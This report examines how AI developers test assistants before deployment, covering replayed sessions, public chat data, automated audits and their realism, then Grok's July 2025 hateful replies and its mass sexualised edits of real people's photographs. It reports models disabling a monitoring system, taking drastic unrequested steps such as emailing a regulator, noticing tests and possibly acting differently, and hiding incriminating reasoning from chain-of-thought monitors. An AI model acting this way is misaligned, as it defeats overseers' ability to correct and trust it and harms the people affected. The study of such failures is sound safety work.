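Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. When the new model issues a command, the simulator writes what the real tool would probably have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the record of the original session and a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services and could run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the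 task.

To measure realism, the team showed a judge model two endings of the same session, one real and one replayed, and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the replayed ending, so it will be about 50% if the judge can't tell them apart. The win rate was 11.6% without the extra material and 49.5% with all of it. The team had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, but a more capable judge might still detect differences that this one missed.

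OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. One example was disabling a monitoring system.

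The fall in serious flags is encouraging, but Astra's replays were easier to recognise as artificial, with a realism win rate of 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. After OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness stated in the models' reasoning doesn't explain Astra's better result.

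It is harder to rule out that some of the improvement came from the monitor failing to detect misbehaviour. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there.

### WildChat for testers without private logs

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with each model's live rates.

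Forecasts from WildChat conversations had an average error of 2.44×, against 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for chats two or three years old, but the forecasts would often mislead someone choosing between two similar models.

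Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked more closely at the errors in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, adding two earlier models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most about 11×. The largest errors came in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the others. Such failures have little chance to occur in WildChat, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

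An independent tester's forecasts would probably be somewhat less accurate than these. Most companies don't show outsiders the full chain of thought. When the graders couldn't read it, the average error in the honesty categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, though that difference may be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll generated their replies with the full set of safety software that surrounds the model in ChatGPT, so an outsider using the API would also have to deal with differences between the API and the product.

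WildChat is more useful for rough comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of its prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that generates high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Perhaps both methods detect the same tendency to misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll also consider that ordinary faults, such as overconfidence and made-up facts, may drive both scores. In that case, the agreement would provide little information about rare and serious failures.

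### Making invented situations more realistic

Replaying old conversations can't test a model in situations that users haven't yet created. For those, testers increasingly use automated audits. In Petri, which Anthropic released, an auditor model plays both the user and the tools and tries to lead the model under test into a particular kind of situation. A judge model then scores the transcript. The auditor has to invent everything in the conversation except the tested model's replies, and models often notice that the situation is made up.

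Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism win rates in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, using a judge to compare each audit with real sessions on other tasks. This is a looser comparison than one between two endings of the same session. Ordinary Petri audits of cheating on coding tasks had a win rate of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor could borrow real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Similar efforts with chat audits, which are closer to what happens on a social platform, didn't work.

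The borrowed material did not make an implausible story convincing. In an audit where the model learned that it was about to be shut down, the win rate stayed near zero until the story was rewritten, which raised it to 15%. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real conversations with each other, it tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests. A model on a social platform might likewise mistake a vicious but genuine thread for a test, so evaluation awareness could affect its behaviour in live use too.

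In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two more techniques in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each move, and a copy of the model under test criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. The second technique runs the model inside a real coding product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, instead of an imitation. The table gives the realism win rates for critique refinement.

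| Model under test | Ordinary Petri audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The technique helped with all four models, but none of the audits came close to 50%. Running the model inside a real product raised Sonnet 4.6's rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%.

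Greater realism also changed what the audits found. Ordinary audits tended to make the harmful request openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the auditor placed the same kind of harm inside routine work, the model often complied. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits. Much of its bad behaviour in ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits didn't provoke these. Kissane and colleagues had found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

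The more realistic audits also followed the intended scenario less closely. For GPT-5.5, the score measuring this fell from 0.88 to 0.73. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount of computing on longer audits with many attempts, they found more bad behaviour, but in less realistic situations. This approach would suit a tester who wants to know the worst a model might do and doesn't suspect it of behaving better when tested.

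Lim and Neo (2026) combined replay with auditing in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and cut each partway through. An auditor then continued the session for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a chosen temptation, such as a colleague's password left in a nearby file. In a sample of 90 audits, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for untouched sessions against other real sessions and 0.29 for audits written from scratch on the same themes.

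Outsiders can use this approach without a company's private logs, and it covers more than one reply. The behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the scenario and the model. These figures are not forecasts, because the auditor arranged the temptation in every session.

### From private chats to public threads

None of these studies replayed threads from a social platform. Williams and colleagues forecast failures in private chats, and they excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Excluding threads with attached files on X could remove the requests about photographs, including the one about the flooded street.

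The random sampling of real openings, the frozen graders and the check against live traffic are most likely to carry over, since none of them depends on a chat being private. The way of splitting the error should also work. X's operator could replay its current model on last week's threads and compare the results with what @grok actually posted. A large difference would show that the replay environment was unsound before anyone relied on it for a new model. Outsiders could attempt a version of this because they can read public threads, but not ChatGPT's logs.

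Search would be harder to reproduce. Someone who replays the flood request a month later may get results that include newspaper reports from after the event. A simulator could return the original results if the new model ran the same search, but it would have to invent the results of a different search. An invented news report could affect whether the model calls the photograph genuine, whereas an invented list of files probably does little damage to a coding test.

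Williams and colleagues replayed one reply at a time because their early experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement, but extra turns may matter more on a platform. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o on the website reinforced delusions more as the conversation went on. A replayed opening contains the old model's earlier replies, not the mistakes that the new model would have made. A replay that stops after one reply also leaves out what follows in a public thread, where other people answer the assistant, quote it and use its words against each other.

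The categories would need to change too. "Fabricated facts" covers only claims that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue. If @grok mistakenly told a thread that the flood photograph was fake, the reply would not count, even though it might publicly embarrass the man who posted the photograph.

Even a perfect forecast of the misbehaviour rate would not measure harm, because deployment simulation counts every bad reply once, however many people see it. Two models with the same rate could do very different amounts of harm if one failed more often in popular threads.

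The openings might also go out of date faster on X than they did on ChatGPT, where outdated openings caused errors of at most about 2.5×. The hypothetical craze for altering photographs would have made the previous month's forecast seven times too low, no matter how faithful the replay was.

Rare failures would be hard to measure this way even if usage stayed the same. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one message in 200,000, and recommends using it alongside red-teaming. At @grok's volume of replies, a failure just below that limit would occur on X about three times every two days. A replay of a million openings would most likely miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies, unless the testers oversampled the situations where they expected it.

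## What people ask an assistant on a public platform

X has the only complete record of requests to @grok. Everyone else has to estimate the target population of situations from public threads. Bobek and colleagues (2025) and Mei and colleagues (2025) did this by sampling Grok's replies and tracing each one back to the request. In *@GROKSET* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues released a collection of whole threads. Wack and Warren sampled only requests for fact-checks.

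### How researchers sampled the requests

| Study | Period | Method of sampling | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | March–May 2025 | Grok's replies, searched minute by minute | All | 169,137 requests |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March–October 2025 | Threads with a Grok reply, up to 300 every six hours | All | 182,707 threads |
| Mei and colleagues | August–November 2025 | Grok's replies, 500 a day | English | 41,735 requests |
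| Wack and Warren | January–February 2026 | One in ten requests containing set phrases such as "is this true" | Mainly English | 47,899 requests |

A quota can distort the proportions of a sample. Mei and colleagues counted 29% of requests in the busiest six hours of the day and 20% in the quietest six. Migliarini and colleagues aimed for the same number of threads from both periods, so a thread from the quiet hours was about 1.4 times as likely to enter their collection. Mei and colleagues avoided this by spreading their 500 replies over the day according to how busy each hour usually was.

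However, their daily quota has a similar effect on busy weeks. In the last seven days of August 2025, people on X made more than 7.1 million requests, compared with an average of about 3.9 million a week over the whole study. Mei and colleagues suspect the surge came from a marketing video that Grok's account posted on 27 August, which had more than 78 million views. They still sampled only 500 replies a day, so a request made during the surge counts for little more than half as much as one made in an ordinary week. A sample like this will underrepresent any kind of request that becomes popular enough to drive up total traffic.

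Sampling can also make regular users look like one-time users. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users made a single request, but someone who uses Grok every week may appear only once in a sample. If a sample contains 1% of all requests, about 96% of the people in it who made ten requests will appear just once. The true share of one-time users is therefore probably lower. The share of regular users affects the mix of requests, because people who appeared more than once in the data used Grok for debate more often (18.6% of their requests, against 10.3%). As more people become regular users, debate may take up more of the traffic.

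### Information, fact-checks and arguments

Mei and colleagues had a language model label each interaction with one or more uses. About half (51%) involved a search for information, and 21.7% involved a fact-check. Users wanted an opinion or advice in 12.8% and something creative, such as a story or a joke, in 12.4%. They asked Grok to back their side of an argument in 18.9% and argued with Grok itself in 13.5%.

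Bobek and colleagues gave each request only one label. They classed 36.6% as requests for information, 17.8% as verification, 12.5% as debate and 9.9% as humour. Renault and colleagues put English fact-checks at 7.6%. These estimates of the share of fact-checks differ more than twofold, mainly because the researchers counted different things. Anyone who uses such a share to build a test set should try more than one value to see whether the conclusion changes.

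The studies agree more closely on subject matter. Politics made up 37% of conversations in Mei and colleagues' data and 38% in Bobek and colleagues'. When people tagged Grok in the first post of a thread, they more often wanted opinions or creative work, while fact-checks and arguments were more common further down. A tester who sends every request as the first message will not reproduce this pattern, even if the overall share of each kind of request is right.

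Mei and colleagues also assigned each interaction a single role that the user expected Grok to play. The commonest was "oracle", a source of answers to almost any question, at 34.6%. Three roles involved disputes and together made up 42.8%:

- **Advocate (19.4%).** The user wants support for a position, often against someone else in the thread.
- **Adversary (12.2%).** The user disagrees with Grok and argues with it, sometimes because it has sided with an opponent.
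- **Truth arbiter (11.2%).** The user asks Grok to decide whether a disputed claim or image is genuine.

In one case of advocacy, a user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people mentioned in a birthday book made for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The second request invites Grok to suggest that real people are guilty by association, but a grader could only recognise this by reading it with the first, which would pass any safety test.

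Mei and colleagues read about 1,000 conversations closely and saw little sycophancy, since Grok often defended its answers when users objected. This is encouraging, because chat products often sided with the writer in Wang and colleagues' test. But an observer on X usually sees only one side of a quarrel, and Grok might have agreed as readily with the other person had they asked first.

Grok also usually complied when users asked it to criticize someone for hateful or abusive posts. The criticism may sometimes be deserved, but if Grok has misread a joke, it publicly accuses someone who didn't ask for its opinion.

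### How tone and persona affect the replies

Migliarini and colleagues checked Grok's replies with Detoxify, a program that scores text for insults, obscenity, threats and similar content. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%. Most of these were obscene or generally abusive, and none counted as a threat or an attack on someone's identity. At 13,000 replies an hour, a 0.09% rate would produce about 280 flagged replies a day.

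Three annotators then read all the flagged replies and found two common patterns, neither of which required an elaborate jailbreak. Some users had asked Grok to speak as a particular character. Others had been coarse or hostile, and Grok had replied in the same tone. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the model's safeguards are shallow, because a request about style can override them.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the annotators read only replies that the program had flagged and so can't say how often Grok stayed polite in equally hostile threads. In some of the flagged replies, Grok only swore when a user had asked it to, which many people would not call a safety failure. To measure the effect of tone, a tester could place the same request in calm and hostile threads and compare the failure rates.

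Still, the finding shows a weakness in the usual refusal test, which uses a single, neutrally worded message and so gives the model no hostile tone to copy. If tone does weaken the safeguards, a model could pass this test and then fail in hostile threads, where people are most likely to ask it to settle an argument.

### Private chats, public threads and benchmarks

Studies of private chatbots find that people mostly use them to write, study, program or get personal advice. Mei and colleagues classed only 0.6% of interactions with an assistant on X under the role of adviser. They also saw little of the emotional dependence and disclosure of secrets that worry researchers who study private chats. People presumably have less reason to confide in an assistant when strangers can read the exchange.

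A refusal benchmark contains yet another mix of requests. Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of requests as harassment, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four. The figure is uncertain because a model labelled the requests, and a few errors can greatly change such a small share. Researchers can examine harassment requests in far more detail with a refusal benchmark.

| Source of situations | What it mostly contains | What it omits or barely covers |
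|---|---|---|
| Public requests to Grok | Questions about news and other people's posts, fact-checks, arguments | Long personal conversations, office work, anything people would rather ask in private |
| Private chat logs | Writing, study, programming, personal advice | Onlookers, quarrels between users, people who never asked for the assistant's opinion, answers that others quote later |
| Refusal benchmarks | Openly harmful requests in a single message | Ordinary questions, earlier posts in a thread, breaking news, confident mistakes about real people |

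Combining a private log with a benchmark would not fill the gaps, since neither contains a thread with several people. *LLMberjack* (2026) notes a long-standing lack of good data sets of such threads and describes a tool for making them. Annotators choose a path through a real tree of replies, and a language model suggests edits to the messages. This should produce more natural threads than writing them from scratch. But the annotators decide which posts to include, so the finished set will not show how often each kind of thread occurs on the platform.

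### Situations missing from the samples

Researchers can collect only what is still on the platform. When Mei and colleagues looked for Grok's replies again after 48 hours, 15% were gone, usually because the user had deleted the request. In Wack and Warren's data, 11.5% of the posts that people had asked about were unavailable by August 2026. Users and moderators have more reason to remove bad posts than good ones, so the surviving posts may understate the rate of abuse. For example, if 0.09% of the surviving replies are abusive but 1% of the deleted ones were (an invented figure), then with 15% deleted, the true rate would be about 0.23%, two and a half times the measured one.

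Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound for this reason. Their collection covers July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and its developer deleted posts praising Hitler, yet Detoxify flagged no attacks on identity in it. They had also halved their quota that month, so they might have collected few threads from a short episode even without deletions.

Unanswered requests are also missing, because the three studies from 2025 all started from Grok's replies, and Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that mentioned it. Besides usage limits, filters may explain some of the missing replies, in which case the samples leave out the requests that the company considered most dangerous. Testing what the model would do without those filters requires the blocked requests too, and only the company has a full record of them. The mix of users who get replies has also changed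 since these studies. According to Wack and Warren, X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

About half of all requests are in languages other than English. Mei and colleagues left these out of their analysis of uses and roles so that they could read the threads themselves. Bobek and colleagues included them, and found that Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic together made up 27.7% of requests. The toxicity check by Migliarini and colleagues used models for English and six other languages, but not for Hindi, Arabic or Japanese. Their figure of 0.09% therefore provides very little evidence about how Grok behaves in those three languages.

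Mei and colleagues found pictures or video in 5% of requests, but they counted only the posts that tag Grok. The flood photograph would be in an earlier post, so a test set built from the wording of requests would leave out the picture that the question is about.

Only 0.1% of Grok's own posts in that study contained media, and all three of the 2025 samples ended before the surge of image requests at the turn of the year. Wack and Warren collected their data in January and February 2026, but they searched for phrases such as "is this true", which requests to alter a photograph would almost never contain. A tester who relied on all four studies would have badly underestimated how common those requests were.

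### Requests and views

A sample of requests gives every reply the same weight, however many people read it, so it describes what the assistant has to handle. A sample of views would describe what people see, because a reply with 1,000 views would be 1,000 times as likely to be included as a reply with one.

These populations differ greatly on X because a few replies receive most of the views. In Mei and colleagues' data, Grok's replies had a median of 20 views and a mean of 147 after 48 hours, so the less-viewed half received at most 7% of all views. Most replies probably have small audiences because the requests come late in a thread, from users with few followers. The typical request came 7.8 hours after the thread began, and half of the requesters had 184 followers or fewer.

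An invented example with the same mean and median shows how much this can matter. Suppose 990 replies have 20 views each and ten have 12,720 each, and the assistant fails in 1% of the little-seen replies and in one of the ten widely seen ones.

| Replies | Number | Bad replies | Total views | Views of bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little seen | 990 | 9.9 | 19,800 | 198 |
| Widely seen | 10 | 1 | 127,200 | 12,720 |
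| All | 1,000 | 10.9 | 147,000 | 12,918 |

About 1.1% of the replies are bad, but they receive 8.8% of the views. If none of the ten popular replies had been bad, bad replies would have received only 0.13% of the views. Bad replies' share of all replies equals their share of views only when being bad and being viewed are uncorrelated. There is good reason to expect a correlation on a social platform, where people share outrageous answers because they are outrageous.

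Wack and Warren found that some results change depending on whether posts are counted once each, by request or by likes. Among posts that Grok had called true or false, it called 51.4% true. Counted by request, the figure was 46.9%, because posts it called false attracted more questions. Weighted by likes, it was 50.7%. Likes made a larger difference for Community Notes, the X programme in which volunteers write corrections and context for posts. Only 15.6% of the posts had notes, but those posts had 33.6% of the likes. The likes are for the posts people asked about, and far fewer people may have seen Grok's answers underneath.

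Exposure is difficult to estimate from a random sample of replies because the most-viewed replies are rare. The 35,375 replies that Mei and colleagues found again had about 5.2 million views in total. One more reply with ten million views would have nearly tripled the mean. Their mean of 147 views is therefore a much less reliable guide to X as a whole than their median of 20.

Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's replies had about 8% fewer likes and 38% fewer replies than posts by people in the same threads. But Grok's replies still averaged 38.8 likes, about 50 times the 0.78 that Mei and colleagues measured. Part of the difference may come from when each group counted the likes. A more important cause is probably that Migliarini and colleagues' method favoured busy threads, a possibility they acknowledge. Their comparison within threads may still be sound, but their averages should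 not be used to estimate a typical reply's audience.

A tester can look for the exceptional threads directly. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* introduces a public tracker of the posts that attract the most English-language fact-check requests, with Grok's typical answer to each. The tracker is a convenient source of widely disputed claims. It would not help a tester find an altered photograph that one user requested and thousands of people then saw, because it ranks posts by how many people asked Grok to check them.

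## Two failures of Grok on X and what testing before them covered

Grok's two best-documented failures on X came from situations that would almost never have appeared in a random sample of its earlier traffic. For most of a day in July 2025, the @grok account posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. From the end of December 2025, it posted millions of sexualised images, many of them altered photographs of real people. Both cases are famous because they were failures, so they can't show how often safety tests give false reassurance. But enough is public about each to compare what the company had tested with what changed afterwards.

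### Sixteen hours in July 2025

xAI published an account of the July failure within days, including a description of how it tests the bot. The company first tests a new version of the model on its own, for raw intelligence and what it calls "general hygiene". It then connects the model to the @grok software and tests the whole system end to end, which includes red-teaming. At this stage it tries out the bot's system prompt and tools against "the distribution of personas on X".

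By this account, xAI did not rely on model-only tests. But personas are kinds of user, and testing with a representative sample of users does not ensure a representative sample of situations. A tester could simulate students, journalists and extremists in the right proportions and still have each of them write to the bot in an empty thread. That would repeat the double standard that Brunswik criticised. xAI did not explain how it built the personas, so they may have come with realistic threads.

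At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares the bot's input went live, adding a block of instructions that the company had stopped using. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the update.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the input to check whether the behaviour changed. Willison reproduced the three lines that xAI blamed. One described the bot as unafraid to offend politically correct people. The other two were instructions to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that the bot had put engaging the user ahead of its other values, and that the line about tone had made it follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

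A single-message refusal test would probably have missed this failure even with the old instructions in place, because it gives the bot no thread whose tone it could copy. Running the assembled system on hostile threads was the most direct way to catch it. xAI did this afterward, testing the repaired bot on simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the failure. The company could have built such a test earlier, since hostile threads were easy to find on X before July.

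xAI would also have had to run the test at the right time. The account describes testing before a new model is connected to the bot, but the update on 7 July changed only the surrounding code. A good set of hostile threads would have helped that night only if the company reran it after every change to the system. xAI said it had since added "pre-release processes" but did not describe them.

A random sample of requests would have been less dependable. Nobody outside the company knows what share of the replies were hateful. If it was one in 1,000 (an invented figure), a test of 1,000 random requests would have had a 37% chance of producing no hateful replies. Mei and colleagues measured 13,000 replies an hour that autumn. At that volume, the same rate would have produced about 200 hateful replies in 16 hours.

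### Whether the model was at fault

xAI wrote that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. In support, it said that no other service running on its models was affected. Musk gave a different explanation on X the same month. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the large general model on which the company builds its products.

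The two explanations are compatible. The old instructions explain why the failure started on the night of 7 July. They don't explain why a model told to be blunt and match a thread's tone would praise Hitler, whom none of the three lines mentions. Another model might have followed the same instructions and merely been rude. The invented figures below, which give the share of hateful replies in hostile threads, show how the instructions and the model could both be causes.

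| | Usual instructions | Old instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's model | 0.1% | 5% |
| A different model | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With these figures, either removing the old instructions or replacing the model would end the failure. The experiments xAI reported varied the instructions, so they cover only the top row and can't rule out the model as a cause. Testing that would require running a different model on the same threads with the same instructions.

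A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, has given a third explanation in a lawsuit over his dismissal. According to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed in June, the instructions were a clumsy attempt to offset a bias in the model. Kim says that in June 2025 he and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups. He says he warned a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, that the model was biased and needed better training.

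These are the claims of a dismissed employee who is seeking damages, and no court has tested them. The timing is also hard to reconcile, because the complaint connects the instructions with Grok 4, which Musk announced to the public on 9 July, a day after the bot went offline. But if Kim's account is broadly right, a study of the model had found a relevant weakness before the deployed system failed. Even then, xAI could not have predicted from a measured bias between racial groups that a code update would turn that bias into praise of Hitler on a public account.

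### Photographs in public threads

In the image failure, users tagged @grok under photographs that other people had posted and asked for versions showing the subjects in less clothing or in sexual poses. The account posted the results in the same threads. This failure did not require a faulty update.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, reports that requests to undress people escalated throughout December. According to a lawsuit by Virginia, described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users that month. On 28 December the @grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls.

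*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), traces a surge in images posted by Grok's X account to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

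That is about 490,000 images a day. In the autumn, the account had posted about 312,000 replies of every kind a day, and only 0.1% of the replies in Mei and colleagues' sample contained media. Image requests had grown from a negligible share of the bot's work to more than its entire earlier workload. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the episode, estimated that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning @grok between 25 December and 1 January asked for an image. The hypothetical craze used earlier, in which photograph requests grew from 1% to 10% of traffic, therefore understated how much usage can shift.

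A forecast based on the autumn's requests would therefore have been badly wrong even if it had measured Grok's behaviour perfectly. A sample from the first three weeks of December should have been more useful because it would have reflected the growing demand, though it still would not have predicted Musk's post.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. On 14 January it announced that @grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

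### Three counts of the images

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The most quoted figure, about 3 million, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

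| | CCDH | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December–8 January | Images from 1–7 January, scaled to 31 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
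| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

Much of the disagreement comes from whom each group counted. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. Counting only women would lower his figure from 53% to about 43%, close to the 41% in The New York Times. CCDH's figure is higher partly because its definition also includes people who were fully dressed but in a sexual pose.

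The periods also differed. Bouchaud's ended on the second day of the surge, while most of CCDH's images came from the surge. People who started making images after Musk's post may have wanted different ones from those already making them. None of the three groups published daily shares, so outsiders can't separate the effect of timing from that of the definition.

All three also relied on AI models to classify the images. Conger and colleagues had people review a selection, and Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so checking it would reveal a very inaccurate classifier but could miss a slight bias.

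Chance in the sampling hardly affects CCDH's main figure. With 20,000 images, the 65% has a margin of about 0.7 points, which puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The margin is much wider for images of apparent children, because the sample contained only 101 of them. Each sampled image stands for about 231 posted ones, which gives CCDH's estimate of about 23,000. A count like this has a standard error roughly equal to its square root, so the 95% range is:

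**101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 in total**

Vergnolle (2026) is therefore wrong to give 23,000 as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The often repeated rate of one such image every 41 seconds is the same estimate spread over 11 days, so it isn't separate evidence.

The range accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't allow for mistakes about age, and a 17-year-old may be indistinguishable from a 19-year-old in a picture. Bouchaud's sample was as large as CCDH's, but he found only 30 images of apparent minors in minimal attire, a difference too big to be due to chance. He searched by hand through the 2% of images in which Google's Gemini model had classified someone as 18 or younger, so he would have missed any minors Gemini had classified as older. He also covered a different period and used a different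 definition.

None of the groups measured how many people saw the images, which is a large part of the harm. CCDH did find that 29 of its 101 images of apparent children were still public on 15 January, which scales up by the same method to about 6,700 images. The company's new limits had stopped some requests but did not affect pictures already in the threads.

### What the images could not show about consent

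A woman may ask for a picture of herself in a swimsuit, and a stranger may ask for the same picture to humiliate her, so the image alone doesn't show whether she consented. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests and did not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. An unknown share of the adults in its estimated 3 million sexualised images had agreed or did not exist. Real children can't give valid consent to such images.

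Bouchaud came closest to measuring the circumstances. In his sample of posts that mentioned @grok, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies, or about 93% of the sample, were under someone else's post. This makes widespread consent look unlikely, but the figure covers all kinds of requests, including fact-checks, and the author of a post may not be the person in the photograph.

Individual cases are much clearer. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who demanded that a sexualised picture of her be deleted and wrote that she had never given permission. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless change, such as a costume. Other users then asked in the comments for sexualised or degrading versions, and Grok complied in all the examples he gives.

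A test that sent only the teenager's request would have shown a harmless exchange. The danger came from the next person in the thread, who had a photograph and a bot that was already taking part. To judge the second request correctly, a grader would need to know that it came from a different user and how old the person in the photograph was.

### After the restrictions

By 13–14 January, the share of @grok's images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, from about half in Bouchaud's sample. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. That is probably right, but the users had also changed. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the restriction to paying subscribers and nearly all of them afterwards. If paying users asked for such images less often, the share would have fallen even with the same safeguards. Someone inside the company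 could separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the change in users by replaying requests from the first week of January on the new system.

The definition also affects how successful the repair looks. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A measure that counts bikinis and underwear would show more improvement than one that counts any sexualised picture of a stranger.

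The new limits on X did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found images far more explicit than those on X. The overwhelming majority of the 2,000 conversations it examined there contained nudity or sexual activity. Its brief doesn't present these conversations as a random sample, so they show that Grok would produce such content but can't be used to estimate how often people asked for it.

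Common Sense Media, by contrast, had judged the account to have weaker rules than the app. Neither system was safer in every respect, because the website allowed more explicit images, while the account posted milder ones publicly, often directly below the victim's own post. A tester who examined only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### What xAI planned to test and what it left to observation

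xAI set out its approach to testing in a risk management framework, which it updated on 20 August 2025, between the two failures. In this version, xAI concentrates on malicious use and loss of control. Its strictest safeguards are for requests that could foreseeably contribute to mass violence, and it gives particular attention to events that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The benchmarks it lists cover virology, laboratory methods, hazardous knowledge, hacking, dishonesty and sycophancy. None of them tests what the model will do to a photograph of a real person. The filters that the framework describes also look for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

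A company can defend this choice, because one altered photograph does far less harm than a biological attack, and a developer with limited time may reasonably start with the worst single event. But expected harm also depends on how many failures occur, and a ranking by harm per failure leaves out a kind of image that the system could post 3 million times in 11 days.

The difficulty of anticipating everything the public will do with a model, noted in the framework, is a weak excuse for the image failure. Deepfakes that show real people in realistic but fake sexual images or videos were already a familiar problem. According to Conger and colleagues, one website hosted 43,000 such videos of 3,800 people in 2023. xAI itself had introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025.

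xAI relied partly on watching the bot in public to catch risks it had not anticipated, and said this helped it find and reduce risks faster. Staff acted quickly in July, but in the winter the first restriction came 11 or 12 days after the apology of 28 December and did not stop paying users. X did not announce a block on sexualised edits of real people until 14 January.

Anyone reading the threads could see the problem by the end of December, so a lack of information can't explain the delay. The company may have had too few people to act on the problem. According to reported internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

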